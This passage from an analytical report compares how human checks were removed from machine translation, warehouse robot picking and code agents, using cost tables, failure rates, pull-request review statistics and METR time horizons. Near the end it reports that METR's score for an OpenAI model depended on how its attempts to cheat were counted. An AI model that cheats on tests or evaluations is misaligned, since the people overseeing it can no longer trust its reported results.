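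The translations it did produce scored about 80% as high as human ones, but correcting them took at least twice as long as correcting a human first draft. Kittredge reports that machine translation with revision cost over 18 cents a word, compared with 14.5 cents for human translation with revision. Supervised operation was therefore not yet useful for these manuals, though METEO was translating forecasts unsupervised in the same years.

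### Weather alerts still had translators

Kittredge noticed that forecasters abandoned the telegraphic style when the weather became dangerous. A bulletin from Winnipeg, for example, told people to be "on the lookout" for severe conditions. Such sentences made up less than 1% of a typical text, but METEO rejected them, so the system had the most trouble with the text that mattered most.

*The Long-Term Forecast for Weather Bulletin Translation* (2005) reported that Canada's weather alerts were still translated by hand while METEO was in daily use for ordinary forecasts. By February 2024, a machine was producing the first draft, and translators who specialise in weather were correcting it around the clock. Environment Canada's *Request for Information regarding the provision of Artificial Intelligence Models for Translation* (2024) puts the workload at about 39,300 alerts and bulletins a year,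 averaging 55 words each. The translators have to finish 90% of the most urgent jobs within two minutes.

The weather service wants to end this review. It has asked suppliers for a system that translates alerts "without human intervention", according to Western Standard. Its reasons are cost and speed. Many alerts can arrive at once during summer storms, and each must wait for a translator. A two-minute delay can matter in a tornado warning, so the human backup adds a risk as well as removing one.

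### How much editing a text deserves

According to Way, the amount of human work on a translation should depend on "the purpose, value and shelf-life of the content". Shelf life matters because a publisher pays for editing once, but an error can mislead every later reader.

The inspection formula from factory work can express the rule in numbers. In this invented example, editing costs 5 cents a word, one machine translation in ten contains a harmful error, and an editor catches 90% of these errors. The other figures in the table are also invented.

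| Text | Cost of editing | Cost of a harmful error | Expected saving from editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message, 20 words, one reader | $1 | $1 | $0.09 |
| Product listing, 100 words, 10,000 views | $5 | $500 (5 cents a view) | $45 |
| Contract, 5,000 words | $250 | $100,000 | $9,000 |

Editing the chat message would cost eleven times what it saves and ruin the conversation by slowing it down. If the message makes no sense, the reader can ask what the sender meant.

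The product listing is worth the cost of editing only if at least about 1,100 people see it, so a shop with a million products might edit only its bestsellers. Better translation would raise that threshold. If only one listing in a hundred had a harmful error, a listing would need about 11,000 views to justify editing.

The contract may have only a few readers, but it binds them for years, and one wrong clause can be ruinous. Editing remains worthwhile until the chance of a harmful error falls below about 0.28%, roughly one and a half nines better than the assumed 10%.

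Way goes further and says that human effort should increase with a text's lifespan "in all cases". Weather alerts are a counterexample, because they expire within hours but their purpose and value still justify keeping a translator on duty all night.

### Choosing which sentences to edit

Translators could see from METEO's rejections which sentences needed their work. Neural systems give no such signal, because they produce a fluent sentence from almost any input. Companies that want to edit only the doubtful sentences therefore use quality estimation, in which a second model scores each translation by comparing it with the original, without needing a correct human translation as a reference. Sentences that score above a threshold go out unedited, and the rest go to a translator.

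*ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (Garland and Berger, 2026) measured how well these scores separate faulty translations from clean ones. It used translations from a 2023 competition in which people had marked every error, including trivial ones. The top-ranked Chinese-to-English system in the sample had at least one error in 799 of 1,177 segments, or 68%. The table gives the best result any quality-estimation model achieved on each translation system. As in the Toronto kidney trial, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

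| Translation system's rank in the sample | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Bottom | 0.81 | 0.83 |

A score of 0.72 is too low for most publishers. Suppose the model's scores for faulty and clean segments follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 90% of the faulty Chinese-to-English segments would then also flag about two-thirds of the clean ones. Translators would read 83% of the text, and about 39% of the unread segments would still contain an error, though often a minor one. Garland and Berger got very similar scores when they counted only more serious errors.

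Quality estimation worked worst on the best translations. *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026) found the same pattern, and its post-editors often chose to edit a different translation from the one the model ranked highest. Machine translation has improved since 2023, so there are fewer errors to find, but the remaining ones are probably harder for a model to detect.

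Disagreement between systems may be a better signal. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tests this idea, among others, on translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist texts. If one system's version of a passage differs greatly from several others, a translator should check it first. But someone has to pay for the extra translations.

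### Current practice

Nearly all professional translation companies keep a person involved. In Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025*, between 90% and 98% of survey respondents who used machine translation or language models did at least some post-editing. A company that edits only one job in ten would count towards that figure, so it doesn't show how much of the output was edited. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* cites European surveys in which the share of professional translation businesses using machine translation rose from over 30% in 2023 to above 50% in 2025.

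No industry survey seems to count how much machine translation reaches readers unedited, but the share by volume must be very large. In 2012 the head of Google Translate said that the service translated about as much in a day as all the world's professional translators did in a year. Even if those professionals had done all their work by post-editing machine output, they would have checked only about 0.3% as many words as Google translated. Most of the unedited words were in text that nobody would have paid a translator for, so the figure doesn't show how much of translators' work machines had taken over.

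The European Commission's translators use machine translation more loosely than post-editors do. The Commission's in-house system, eTranslation, has offered neural translation since 2017. In *Multidimensional assessment of the eTranslation output for English–Slovene*, Arnejšek and Unk (2020) describe how their department used it. Translators could let it suggest the next words as they typed, search it for a phrase, or correct individual sentences. There was no record of anyone running a whole document through it and correcting the result. In a 2018 survey, 29 of 43 translators used machine translation for every or almost every job, and one never did.

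The Slovene translators collected the system's mistakes. It turned the city of Christchurch into "Christmas church", confused "skill" with "kill", and sometimes dropped the word "not". They found that the neural system's errors could take more concentration to catch than the older system's, partly because people trusted the neural output more.

A translator's corrections don't always make up for a poor machine draft. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared several systems on specialised texts, and translators who started from weaker machine output, such as eTranslation's, produced weaker final versions. Language-technology experts in the same study avoided this with eTranslation. Post-editors also make unnecessary changes. Way cites a 2013 study of translation into French and Spanish in which only about half of the edits corrected real errors, so counting edits overstates how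 often the machine is wrong.

| Use | First supervised use in real work | First unsupervised public service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian weather forecasts (METEO) | None recorded here | 1977 | About zero; review may have returned by 1996 |
| Free web translation | None | 1997 | Zero |
| Canadian weather alerts | Between 2005 and 2024 | Open at last report | About 2 years or more |
| EU documents, English to Slovene | By 2012 | Still open in 2019 | More than 6 years |

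METEO's developers chose a very narrow kind of text, and web translation had users who would put up with errors, so the two zeros don't mean that translation was easier to automate than driving.

### Where the law requires a reviewer

American health providers that receive federal money must have a qualified human translator review some machine translations. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires this when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. A consent form qualifies. An appointment reminder might not, although accuracy could be considered essential if a wrong date would cause a patient to miss surgery.

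The requirement comes from a wider anti-discrimination rule of May 2024. In October 2025, a federal court struck down provisions of the rule on gender identity, but the Federal Register (2026) states that the rest remains in force. The review requirement was still in the official text in July 2026. Slator's *US endorses post edited machine translation Obamacare rules* reports that an earlier version of the health rule already accepted automated translation only if a qualified translator had checked and edited it.

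The American rule sets no error rate below which a provider may drop the reviewer, so even a perfect translation system would need one for these texts until the government changes the rule.

Canada regulates the result instead. Federal bodies must publish in English and French at the same time and in equal quality, but this duty doesn't require a human translator. The weather service can therefore consider full automation if it can show that the quality is equal, which may be difficult. In a report by the American Translators Association, *Canadian government to pilot AI translation tool in six departments*, the union leader Nathan Prier said that French speakers can tell when they are reading an AI translation, and called full automation of the government's translation service "a very bad idea". His union has jobs to protect, but a test in which French speakers compared unlabelled human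 and machine versions could settle whether they can tell the difference.

### Who bears the risk of an error

Someone who runs a foreign hotel review through a free translator knows that a machine produced the result, so they can decide how far to trust it and look for another source if the decision matters. A publisher's readers may not know that a machine was involved, and many can't read the original, so they rely on the publisher to get the translation right. An error rate that is acceptable to the person reading the hotel review can therefore be unacceptable to the publisher.

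Readers now face fewer translation errors than in 1997, but they are less likely to notice them, which also makes it harder to accept the risk knowingly. In the early days of web translation, readers could tell from the clumsy grammar that they shouldn't rely on the output. Way points out that a neural system can produce a perfect sentence that isn't a translation of the original at all. If it drops a "not" from a dosage instruction, the grammar will still look correct.

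A publisher can shift some of the risk back to readers by labelling a page as machine-translated and linking to the original. Under the American health rule, a label isn't enough for a critical text, so a hospital breaks the rule if it gives a patient an unreviewed machine translation of a consent form. The patient can still run the English form through the same software at home.

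## Warehouse robots: transport without people, picking with remote help

Removing the human backup was easy for moving shelves, which Amazon's robots do with nobody watching each machine. Robots that pick single items off those shelves still pass many cases to people, even though a mistake such as dropping a bottle of shampoo is usually cheap and is obvious right away, while a mistranslated clause can go unnoticed for years.

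By October 2026, Amazon had more than a million robots, most of which moved things around. Only a few thousand were arms that could pick up an item or package, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026).

### How fences and floor markers made transport easy

In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a Massachusetts company that sold warehouse robots to other businesses. Its low, flat robots drive under a fabric shelving unit called a pod, lift it and carry it to a worker at the edge of the storage area. The worker picks out the item, so the robot doesn't need to distinguish one item from another.

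Warehouse robots avoid many problems because their surroundings are controlled. BTW Media describes storage floors that people can enter only under tight control. The robots follow a fixed network of paths and read floor markers to find their position, while central software assigns their jobs. They don't encounter the pedestrians, bad weather or unfamiliar streets that cause many of a self-driving car's rare failures. Restricting access to the floor keeps people away from the machines, as platform doors do on a metro line. A robot that loses its position can stop, which delays a few orders.

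People enter the robots' area only on call, in the rare cases when something goes wrong. A 2019 project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, summarised by BTW Media, lists fallen products, spills, broken-down robots and dirty floor markers. Before anyone can walk in to fix the problem, staff may have to close off an area much larger than the problem itself, which blocks routes and leaves pickers with nothing to do.

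Robots that share space with people have spread more slowly. Amazon has robots of some kind in more than 300 facilities, but Proteus, which senses people and steers around them, operates at 25 of the company's American fulfilment centres. It moves wheeled carts, mostly near the loading docks.

Amazon also says that robots play a role in 75% of customer orders. This figure doesn't measure coverage, because an order counts even if a robot only brought the shelf and a person did the rest.

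### What can go wrong in a pick

Amazon ran public picking competitions from 2015 to 2017. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) surveyed the 26 teams that entered the first competition. The 2017 winners succeeded on 72% of grasps and took 30 seconds per attempt.

Amazon's own shelf-picking robot, Vulcan Pick, began filling real orders in October 2024. Park, Kulick and colleagues, in *Vulcan Pick*, describe how it works and where it fails. A typical shelf compartment holds two to eight products behind elastic bands. One arm pulls the bands aside, and a second arm then goes through five steps:

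1. **See.** A camera photographs the compartment, and software compares each object with stored pictures of the product. It may fail if the item is hidden, or if black and white versions of the same earbuds sit side by side.
2. **Choose a grasp.** The software generates about 1,000 possible grasps per object and rejects those that would hit something. If only an item's narrow edge faces forward, there may be nowhere for the suction cup to hold.
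3. **Lift.** The arm pulls the item over the lip of the compartment. The item can catch on the lip and come off the cup.
4. **Verify.** The camera tracks every object ten times a second. If a neighbouring item is about to come out too, the robot pushes it back in.
5. **Place.** The robot drops the item onto a conveyor just below. If it falls too far, it can bounce onto the floor.

The table shows what happened to the 6,561 requests that Amazon sent to the robot from January to March 2025.

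| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Picked successfully | 4,690 | 71.5% |
| Tried to pick and failed | 467 | 7.1% |
| Found no safe way to pick | 1,246 | 19.0% |
| Could not open the elastic bands | 117 | 1.8% |
| System fault | 41 | 0.6% |

Amazon's headline success rate of 91% counts only the 5,157 requests where the robot tried to take the item. The robot completed 71.5% of all the requests it received. Both rates exclude the hardest cases, which a filter had already sent to people. Before Amazon added the filter, the robot found no safe pick for more than 60% of requests. The system is meant to take up to 80% of customer requests. If the filter let that many through, the robot completed about 57% of all customer requests.

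Most failures did little harm. In about two-thirds of them, the robot didn't get the item out, and in about a quarter it pulled out more than one. It damaged only seven items. Watching the item and trying again raised the success rate from 86% to 91%.

Robots have more trouble putting items onto crowded shelves. In *Stow*, Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) analysed 100,000 attempts by another Amazon robot, which succeeded in 85.9% of them. In another 9.3% it kept hold of the item and could try elsewhere, but 4.8% ended in a defect, usually something falling to the floor. The robot was nearly as fast as people, at 224 items an hour against 243, and at that pace it knocks or drops something onto the floor about every six minutes.

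Packages are easier to pick, because they come in fewer shapes and protect what is inside. Amazon's Robin arms lift them from a pile one at a time, and by 2023 they were handling up to 6 million a day, according to Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023). In a production test with about 1.16 million picks per method, software that had learned from past picks raised the success rate from 92.3% to 93.7%. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) reports that another method cut failures by 20% in test cells, over 2 million picks. Each gain cut failures by about a fifth, so Amazon would need about ten of them to make failures ten times rarer.

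### How far to trust the figures

These numbers come from Amazon staff. BTW Media points out that Amazon is both the developer and the main customer, so independent comparisons are scarce. The papers are still better evidence than most company claims because they report the number of refusals and break down failures by type.

University teams report similar trouble with clutter. *Towards Reliable Sequential Object Picking in Clutter* (2026) describes the system that came second in a 2025 robot competition. In ten laboratory trials, the system retrieved an average of 68% of the objects in a bin within the time limit. *OPA-Pack* (2025) reports tests of a robot that packs objects into a container. Only 2% of its picks failed, but 11% of the objects slid more than 2 centimetres after the robot placed them. These results cannot confirm Amazon's figures because the objects and time limits were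 different.

Sally Miller, the global chief information officer of DHL Supply Chain, which has 7,000 robots, said the company had turned down more types of robot than it had adopted. Warehouse Automation's *Why Robots Still Fall Short on Warehouse Complexity* quotes her and reports that Sparrow, one of Amazon's most advanced robotic arms, could take items from the top of a container but was poor at finding one buried underneath.

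### Plus One's crew chiefs

Plus One Robotics sells software that guides robot arms as they pick parcels, and provides remote workers, called crew chiefs, to help. When its confidence falls below a threshold, the software sends a picture to a crew chief, who clicks on the parcel to pick next. *Robots Work, People Rule*, by Suay, Majumdar and Grollman, says this takes 5 to 6 seconds. Without remote help, a worker has to walk to the robot, which can take minutes.

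Plus One's chief executive, Erik Nieves, told Robotics 24/7 that a stopped robot is rarely broken and usually just "confused". Someone in another building can therefore often restart it with a click.

Suppose a robot makes 600 picks an hour and needs help with 2% of them, and each request takes a person 6 seconds to answer. The robot sends 12 requests an hour, which take 72 seconds of human time. The staffing formula for on-call help gives a maximum of 50 such robots per person, or 40 if the person should be busy only 80% of the time.

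| Share of picks that need help | Human time per robot-hour | Most robots per person |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 38 minutes | 1.6 |
| 10% | 6 minutes | 10 |
| 2% | 72 seconds | 50 |
| 0.3% | 11 seconds | 333 |

The first row uses the rate from an early Plus One installation, where about 23,000 of 36,000 picks over 15 weeks triggered a request for help. The vision software was trained on only about 9,000 images and did badly on the parcels that actually arrived. Retraining on the crew chiefs' answers recovered most of the lost precision. Nieves doubts that crew chiefs can answer much faster, so the savings have to come from fewer requests.

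Faster robots need more help per hour. Nieves says parcel robots must make at least 25 picks a minute, or 1,500 an hour. If they need help with 2% of those picks, one person can cover only 20 robots.

Remote help also keeps the robots busy. Plus One now says a request takes about 10 seconds from start to finish, including 4 seconds to send the picture, so a robot that makes 12 requests per hour of picking waits two minutes. If someone had to walk three minutes to the robot for each request, it would wait 36 minutes.

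### Replacing the crew chief with an AI model

The company has also tried to automate the crew chiefs' work. Plus One Robotics' *From Human-in-the-Loop to AI-in-the-Loop* describes an experiment with Google DeepMind and the consultancy 66degrees, based on 6,000 difficult cases that crew chiefs had already solved. One AI model outlined every object in the picture, and Google's Gemini then chose which to pick.

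Expert crew chiefs accepted 80% of Gemini's choices, while crew chiefs get more than 95% right on the first try. Gemini chose the same object as the crew chief less than 30% of the time, but a different choice wasn't necessarily wrong, because a pile often has several parcels that a robot could safely take next. The model's average response time ranged from 3 to 7 seconds, similar to a person's, but some answers took up to 22 seconds.

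If 2% of picks need help, the model would make a bad choice on about 0.4% of all picks, compared with at most 0.1% for people. The comparison is rough because experts judged the model's choices from pictures and no robot carried them out. Plus One decided not to let the model work alone, but is considering having it suggest a parcel for the crew chief to approve. This would save some effort but keep a person involved in every request.

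The experiment also left out the crew chiefs' rarest job, spotting unexpected faults such as a torn belt or a burst box. If a box spills its contents, for example, Nieves says a robot might pick up each loose item and send it down a line built for parcels. For that reason, Plus One doesn't train its software on everything crew chiefs do.

Nieves thinks a warehouse with no human help would work "for about two days", until a product arrived in new packaging. Plus One earns money from that help, so it has an interest in this view. But the early installation shows that a robot's software can fail on new parcels.

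### Unattended shifts at Brightpick's customers

Jan Zizka, chief executive of Brightpick, which makes mobile picking robots, is more optimistic. He says in *How to achieve lights-out warehousing* that some customers already run full shifts without direct human supervision, and he reports a pick success rate of 99.7% during those shifts. Anything that needs a person waits until staff return.

Zizka thinks robots need to succeed 99.9999% of the time to run an entire warehouse with hardly any people, which means less than one human intervention per million actions. Failures would have to fall from 0.3% to 0.0001%, a factor of 3,000, or about 3.5 nines. At the pace Karpathy described for self-driving cars, the years-left formula gives roughly 6 to 9 years.

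Both percentages come from the company, but the 99.7% is per pick and the target is per robot action. If a pick takes five actions, the current failure rate is about 0.06% per action, which is only 2.8 nines short of the target.

### Dating transport and picking

| Task | First supervised use in real work | First routine unsupervised use | Gap | Human help that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving shelves on restricted floors (Kiva, Amazon) | None recorded here | By 2012 | About zero | Staff who clear stopped robots and fallen goods |
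| Picking parcels (Plus One) | None recorded here | By about 2019 | About zero | Crew chiefs and staff on site |
| Picking items from shelves (Vulcan Pick) | October 2024 | Open | More than 2 years | Manual stations for refused and failed picks |
| Picking items (Brightpick) | Unknown | Already happening, start date unknown | Unknown | Staff who deal with the night's exceptions |

Plus One calls its method "supervised autonomy", but a crew chief steps in only when a robot sends a request, so it counts as unsupervised operation with on-call help. The gap between supervised and unsupervised operation was about zero because the company let its robots work alone on easy parcels from the start. But coverage at the early installation was only about 36%. The years of development in parcel picking went into raising coverage, which the length of the gap doesn't measure.

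Amazon has used Vulcan only on a limited scale, with wider use expected in 2027, so Vulcan's gap has not ended yet. The wait for a robot that can routinely pick from Amazon's shelves has already lasted more than 11 years, counting from the first picking competition in 2015.

A company may stop using a robot even if it works. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) announced an Amazon system that coordinated several picking arms, but according to a note added four months later, Amazon no longer uses the system.

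### Why someone still has to be in the building

A failed pick often wastes only a few seconds. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025), which covers another Amazon system, explains that the robot can try again if the item stays undamaged in its container. Other failures are much more disruptive. A dropped item may need a person to remove it or may get in the way of other robots, and picking two items at once causes errors later in the process.

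Crew chiefs can choose a parcel from a picture, but they can't pick one up off the floor or replace a broken part. Christina Gomez-Terry, Plus One's vice president of operations, told Robotics & Automation News that hoses tear after about half a million cycles, and not always in the same place. She wants designers to aim from the start for at least an hour between human interventions.

An hour between interventions is far too short for robots to run unattended overnight. Ten robots that each make 600 picks an hour make 48,000 picks in an eight-hour night. If any jam stops the whole line, a 90% chance of getting through the night requires no more than one jam in about 456,000 picks, or one in 760 hours of work by one robot. That is nearly three nines better than one intervention an hour, and close to Zizka's one in a million.

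The requirement is much looser if a jam stops only one robot. If jams happened once in 10,000 picks and each stopped one robot until morning, the ten robots would still finish about 79% of the night's work. This may be why Brightpick's customers can already run unattended shifts with robots whose reliability is several nines short of the company's target. Plus One uses the same idea on a smaller scale for some parcel carriers. When a robot picks up two parcels at once, the conveyor runs backwards and drops them into a reject bin. The robot keeps working, and an employee deals with the rejected parcels later.

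Handing a failed job to people can cause delays. When Vulcan can't pick an item, another robot has to take the whole pod to a manual station, and Park and colleagues warn that these extra trips could congest the floor. They want a better filter so that Vulcan receives fewer requests for items it can't pick.

Most warehouse workers do jobs that robots don't do yet, rather than serving as a backup. For example, one person feeds three of Amazon's stowing robots, checking each item for damage and putting it on the conveyor. A manager quoted in Warehouse Automation said that about 100 of the 2,500 jobs at an Amazon warehouse near Nashville involved looking after robots, though a company spokesman said 200 was typical. Amazon's newer warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, was also due to employ 2,500 people.

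Amazon may first try to remove most of the people from a simpler kind of building. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) reports on an internal plan for sites that put packages in order for loading into delivery vehicles. Robots there would handle only packages, so they would not have to find small items hidden behind others.

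## Code agents: from approving each line to merging without review

A developer can often undo a faulty software change within minutes, while a dropped item can stop a warehouse robot until someone walks over. This makes it less risky to let AI agents change code without a reviewer, and many projects seem to do so. In one sample of public projects from the summer of 2026, more than half of the merged changes written by agents had no recorded human reviewer.

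### Four places for a human check

A person can check code that an AI system writes at four points. A developer can accept each suggestion as it appears, permit each action before an agent takes it, review the finished pull request, or approve the release to users.

GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in June 2021, suggested the next line or function, and the developer had to accept each suggestion before it entered the file. Code agents write and test a whole change themselves. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) dates the earliest of the five agents it studied, Cognition's Devin, to March 2024. Devin worked on its own remote computer, so nobody had to approve each line or command, though at first it could not open pull requests.

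Anthropic's Claude Code followed in February 2025. It runs on the developer's machine and normally requires approval before it edits files or runs commands, but the developer can turn this requirement off. OpenAI's Codex, a Copilot agent and Google's Jules came out in May 2025. They work in the background and submit their changes as pull requests. Codex alone produced about 1.1 million pull requests on public GitHub projects from June to August.

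Some companies had stopped approving releases long before code agents existed. In 2009 Timothy Fitz, an engineer at the chat company IMVU, described releasing every change that passed the automated tests, about 50 times a day. At a company that releases this way, the pull request is a person's last chance to stop a bad change before release.

| Human check | First supervised use | First routine use without the check | Gap |
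|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting each suggestion | June 2021 (Copilot) | March 2024 (Devin) | About 2.75 years |
| Permitting each action | None recorded here | March 2024 (Devin) | About zero |
| Reviewing the pull request | March 2024 at the earliest | By July 2025 | At most 16 months |
| Approving the release | Before agents existed | By 2009, for code written by people | Not applicable |

The third row fits this report's main measure best, because a merged pull request takes effect in the project. Counting from Copilot would give a gap of about four years, but completing a line is a different task from writing a whole change. The first row has a similar problem, because developers still accept Copilot's suggestions one by one, while agents produce a larger piece of work that people check at the end.

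A developer who lets a code agent answer reviewers without approval may accidentally let it release software too. Claude Code can watch a pull request and respond to failed tests and reviewers' comments. It makes a change when it is confident and asks the developer when a comment is ambiguous. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that the agent's replies appear under the developer's own account, and that some projects use comments to trigger a deployment, so a reply could start one.

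### Which projects merge without review

Much of the research uses the dataset from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents made to public GitHub projects up to 1 August 2025. It includes comments and reviews for the 33,596 pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark).

Projects in the dataset tend to merge either all of their agents' pull requests without review or none of them, and mature projects more often choose none. The changes merged without review are smaller and more focused than the rest. Maintainers, the people who run a project, merge agents' work without review more often than people's work, but they are more careful when an agent deletes existing code.

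Projects that have merged an agent's work before also tend to accept more of its changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make software run faster. Projects new to an agent accepted 37% of these changes, while those that had already merged at least 20 of its pull requests accepted 70%. The projects that merged nearly everything accepted 96% of Codex's fixes, and 97% of those accepted fixes were merged without third-party review.

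That pattern could mean that agents earn trust by doing good work, but projects that dislike agents also stop using them, so only projects that like them build up a long record. Among Copilot fixes that maintainers closed without comment, the accepted and rejected ones were similar in size and description. The accepted ones came from projects that had merged more of the agent's work before, so the decision may depend on the project's habits as much as on the code.

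Mature projects probably keep review because a bug in a library that thousands of companies use does far more damage than one in a weekend project. These projects also have rules about who must approve a change and several people who know the code. Someone working alone on a small project would have to find a reviewer first.

### Two counts from 2026

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) counted 230 agent-written pull requests that public projects merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026. Each project belonged to an organisation or had at least 10 stars. No human reviewer appeared on GitHub for 44.3% of the pull requests.

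In a second count, reported in Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026), the share was 54.5% of 268 pull requests from 16 July to 14 August. Chance alone would seldom produce a rise that large, but the mix of agents also changed. The later count includes a new agent, ZCode, with a review rate of only 13%.

| Agent | Human reviewer recorded, May–June | Human reviewer recorded, July–August |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 70.7% |
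| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 79.5% |
| Devin | 41.7% | 32.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 32.0% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 44.4% |

Three of the five rates fell and two rose, so it is too early to say that review is disappearing. Both counts also exclude private projects, where most commercial software is written.

### Why a missing review proves little

Amplifying counts a change as reviewed only if GitHub lists a human reviewer other than the author. But an agent often works through the developer's own account, and GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests. So if a developer reads every line that Claude Code wrote and then merges the change, it would still count as unreviewed.

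*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the same account submitted and merged the pull request in 77.5% of merged agent changes, compared with 57.6% of human ones. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study by Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of 25,264 agent pull requests. A single developer did all the reviewing and fixing in 78.9% of them. Small teams mostly kept to one reviewer even when they had more than 30 agent pull requests in three months.

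Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, inspected 364 merged pull requests by hand. In 28, a reviewer's comments led the agent to revise its work, and in another 28 the reviewer added corrections directly. The records of 288, or 79.1%, showed neither. Some of those reviewers may have read the code closely and found nothing wrong, while others may have merged it without review.

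A recorded review can also involve little or no checking. In Amplifying's first count, half of Codex's merged changes went in within 11 minutes, which is long enough to read a small change but not a large one.

A project's rules are a better guide to whether it supervises its agents. GitHub lets a project block any merge that lacks another person's approval, and this setting shows that someone has the job of checking. The 44.3% figure for the May and June sample is therefore closer to an upper limit on unsupervised merging than to an estimate of it.

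### How good agents' code is

Projects merge most of what agents submit. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects merged 71.5% of the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's smaller set, with the highest rates for documentation, build files and test automation. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests by Claude Code, compared with 91.0% of human ones. Of the merged Claude Code pull requests, 54.9% needed no revision.

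Merge rates are a poor measure of how often agents fail, because changes can be rejected for other reasons or merged with bugs that nobody has noticed yet. Peralta and colleagues could attribute only 35.7% of 353 rejections to a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% had other causes, such as a duplicate or an abandoned plan, and the rest had no visible reason.

Later edits offer some evidence about hidden problems. Popescu and colleagues followed the code from about 110,000 pull requests and found that developers changed or replaced agents' code more than people's code. The agents' code may have been worse, but agents also did most of their work in projects with few stars, which may be younger and change faster anyway.

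METR (2026) tested quality more directly by asking four maintainers from three well-known Python projects to review 296 AI-written changes as if they were real submissions. The changes were attempts to fix 95 old issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which uses automatic tests to decide whether a fix works. Five models wrote the changes, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

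Reviewers disagree about what good code is, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before. They accepted 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, which turned a raw rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

Some changes failed because they did not fix the issue or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the main improvement was that more changes passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

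A company that plans never to read its code may not care about style, so the rejection rate may exaggerate the problem for it. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer can respond to comments, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Newer models do better work but still fall well short of passing every review. In October 2026 Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. The following month Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best score in its comparison. This figure isn't comparable with METR's, because the tasks are different and METR's "half" covers only changes that had already passed the tests. Human developers might not score 100% either, since the maintainers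 in METR's study rejected almost a third of their own projects' past fixes.

### What METR's time horizon says about unaided work

METR's time horizon is another way to estimate how far agents are from working alone. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates. The horizon measures difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

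Unsupervised use needs a much higher success rate than supervised use, so the gap between a model's 50% and 80% time horizons (the lengths of task it can complete at those success rates) gives a rough idea of how long the move from one to the other will take. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon would have to double about two and a half times to match the 50% horizon, which would take about 11 months at METR's recent figure of one doubling every 131 days.

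The same curve can be extended to higher success rates.

| Success rate | Longest task for GPT-5 | Wait until agents do 2-hour-17-minute tasks at this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | None |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 0.9 years |
| 90% (extrapolated) | 9 minutes | 1.4 years |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 30 seconds | 2.9 years |

The last two rows depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, though both are tenfold increases. The estimated doubling time is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed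 for errors in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% each time.

Agents newer than GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, have far longer 50% horizons, but the estimates are too uncertain to support the same calculation. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The Decoder reports at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long.

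Cheating makes the newest figures even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how it scored attempts to cheat. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR's staff check suspicious runs by hand. Without that check, a company that merges whatever passes its tests would accept the work that METR marked as cheating.

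### How Anthropic uses its own agents

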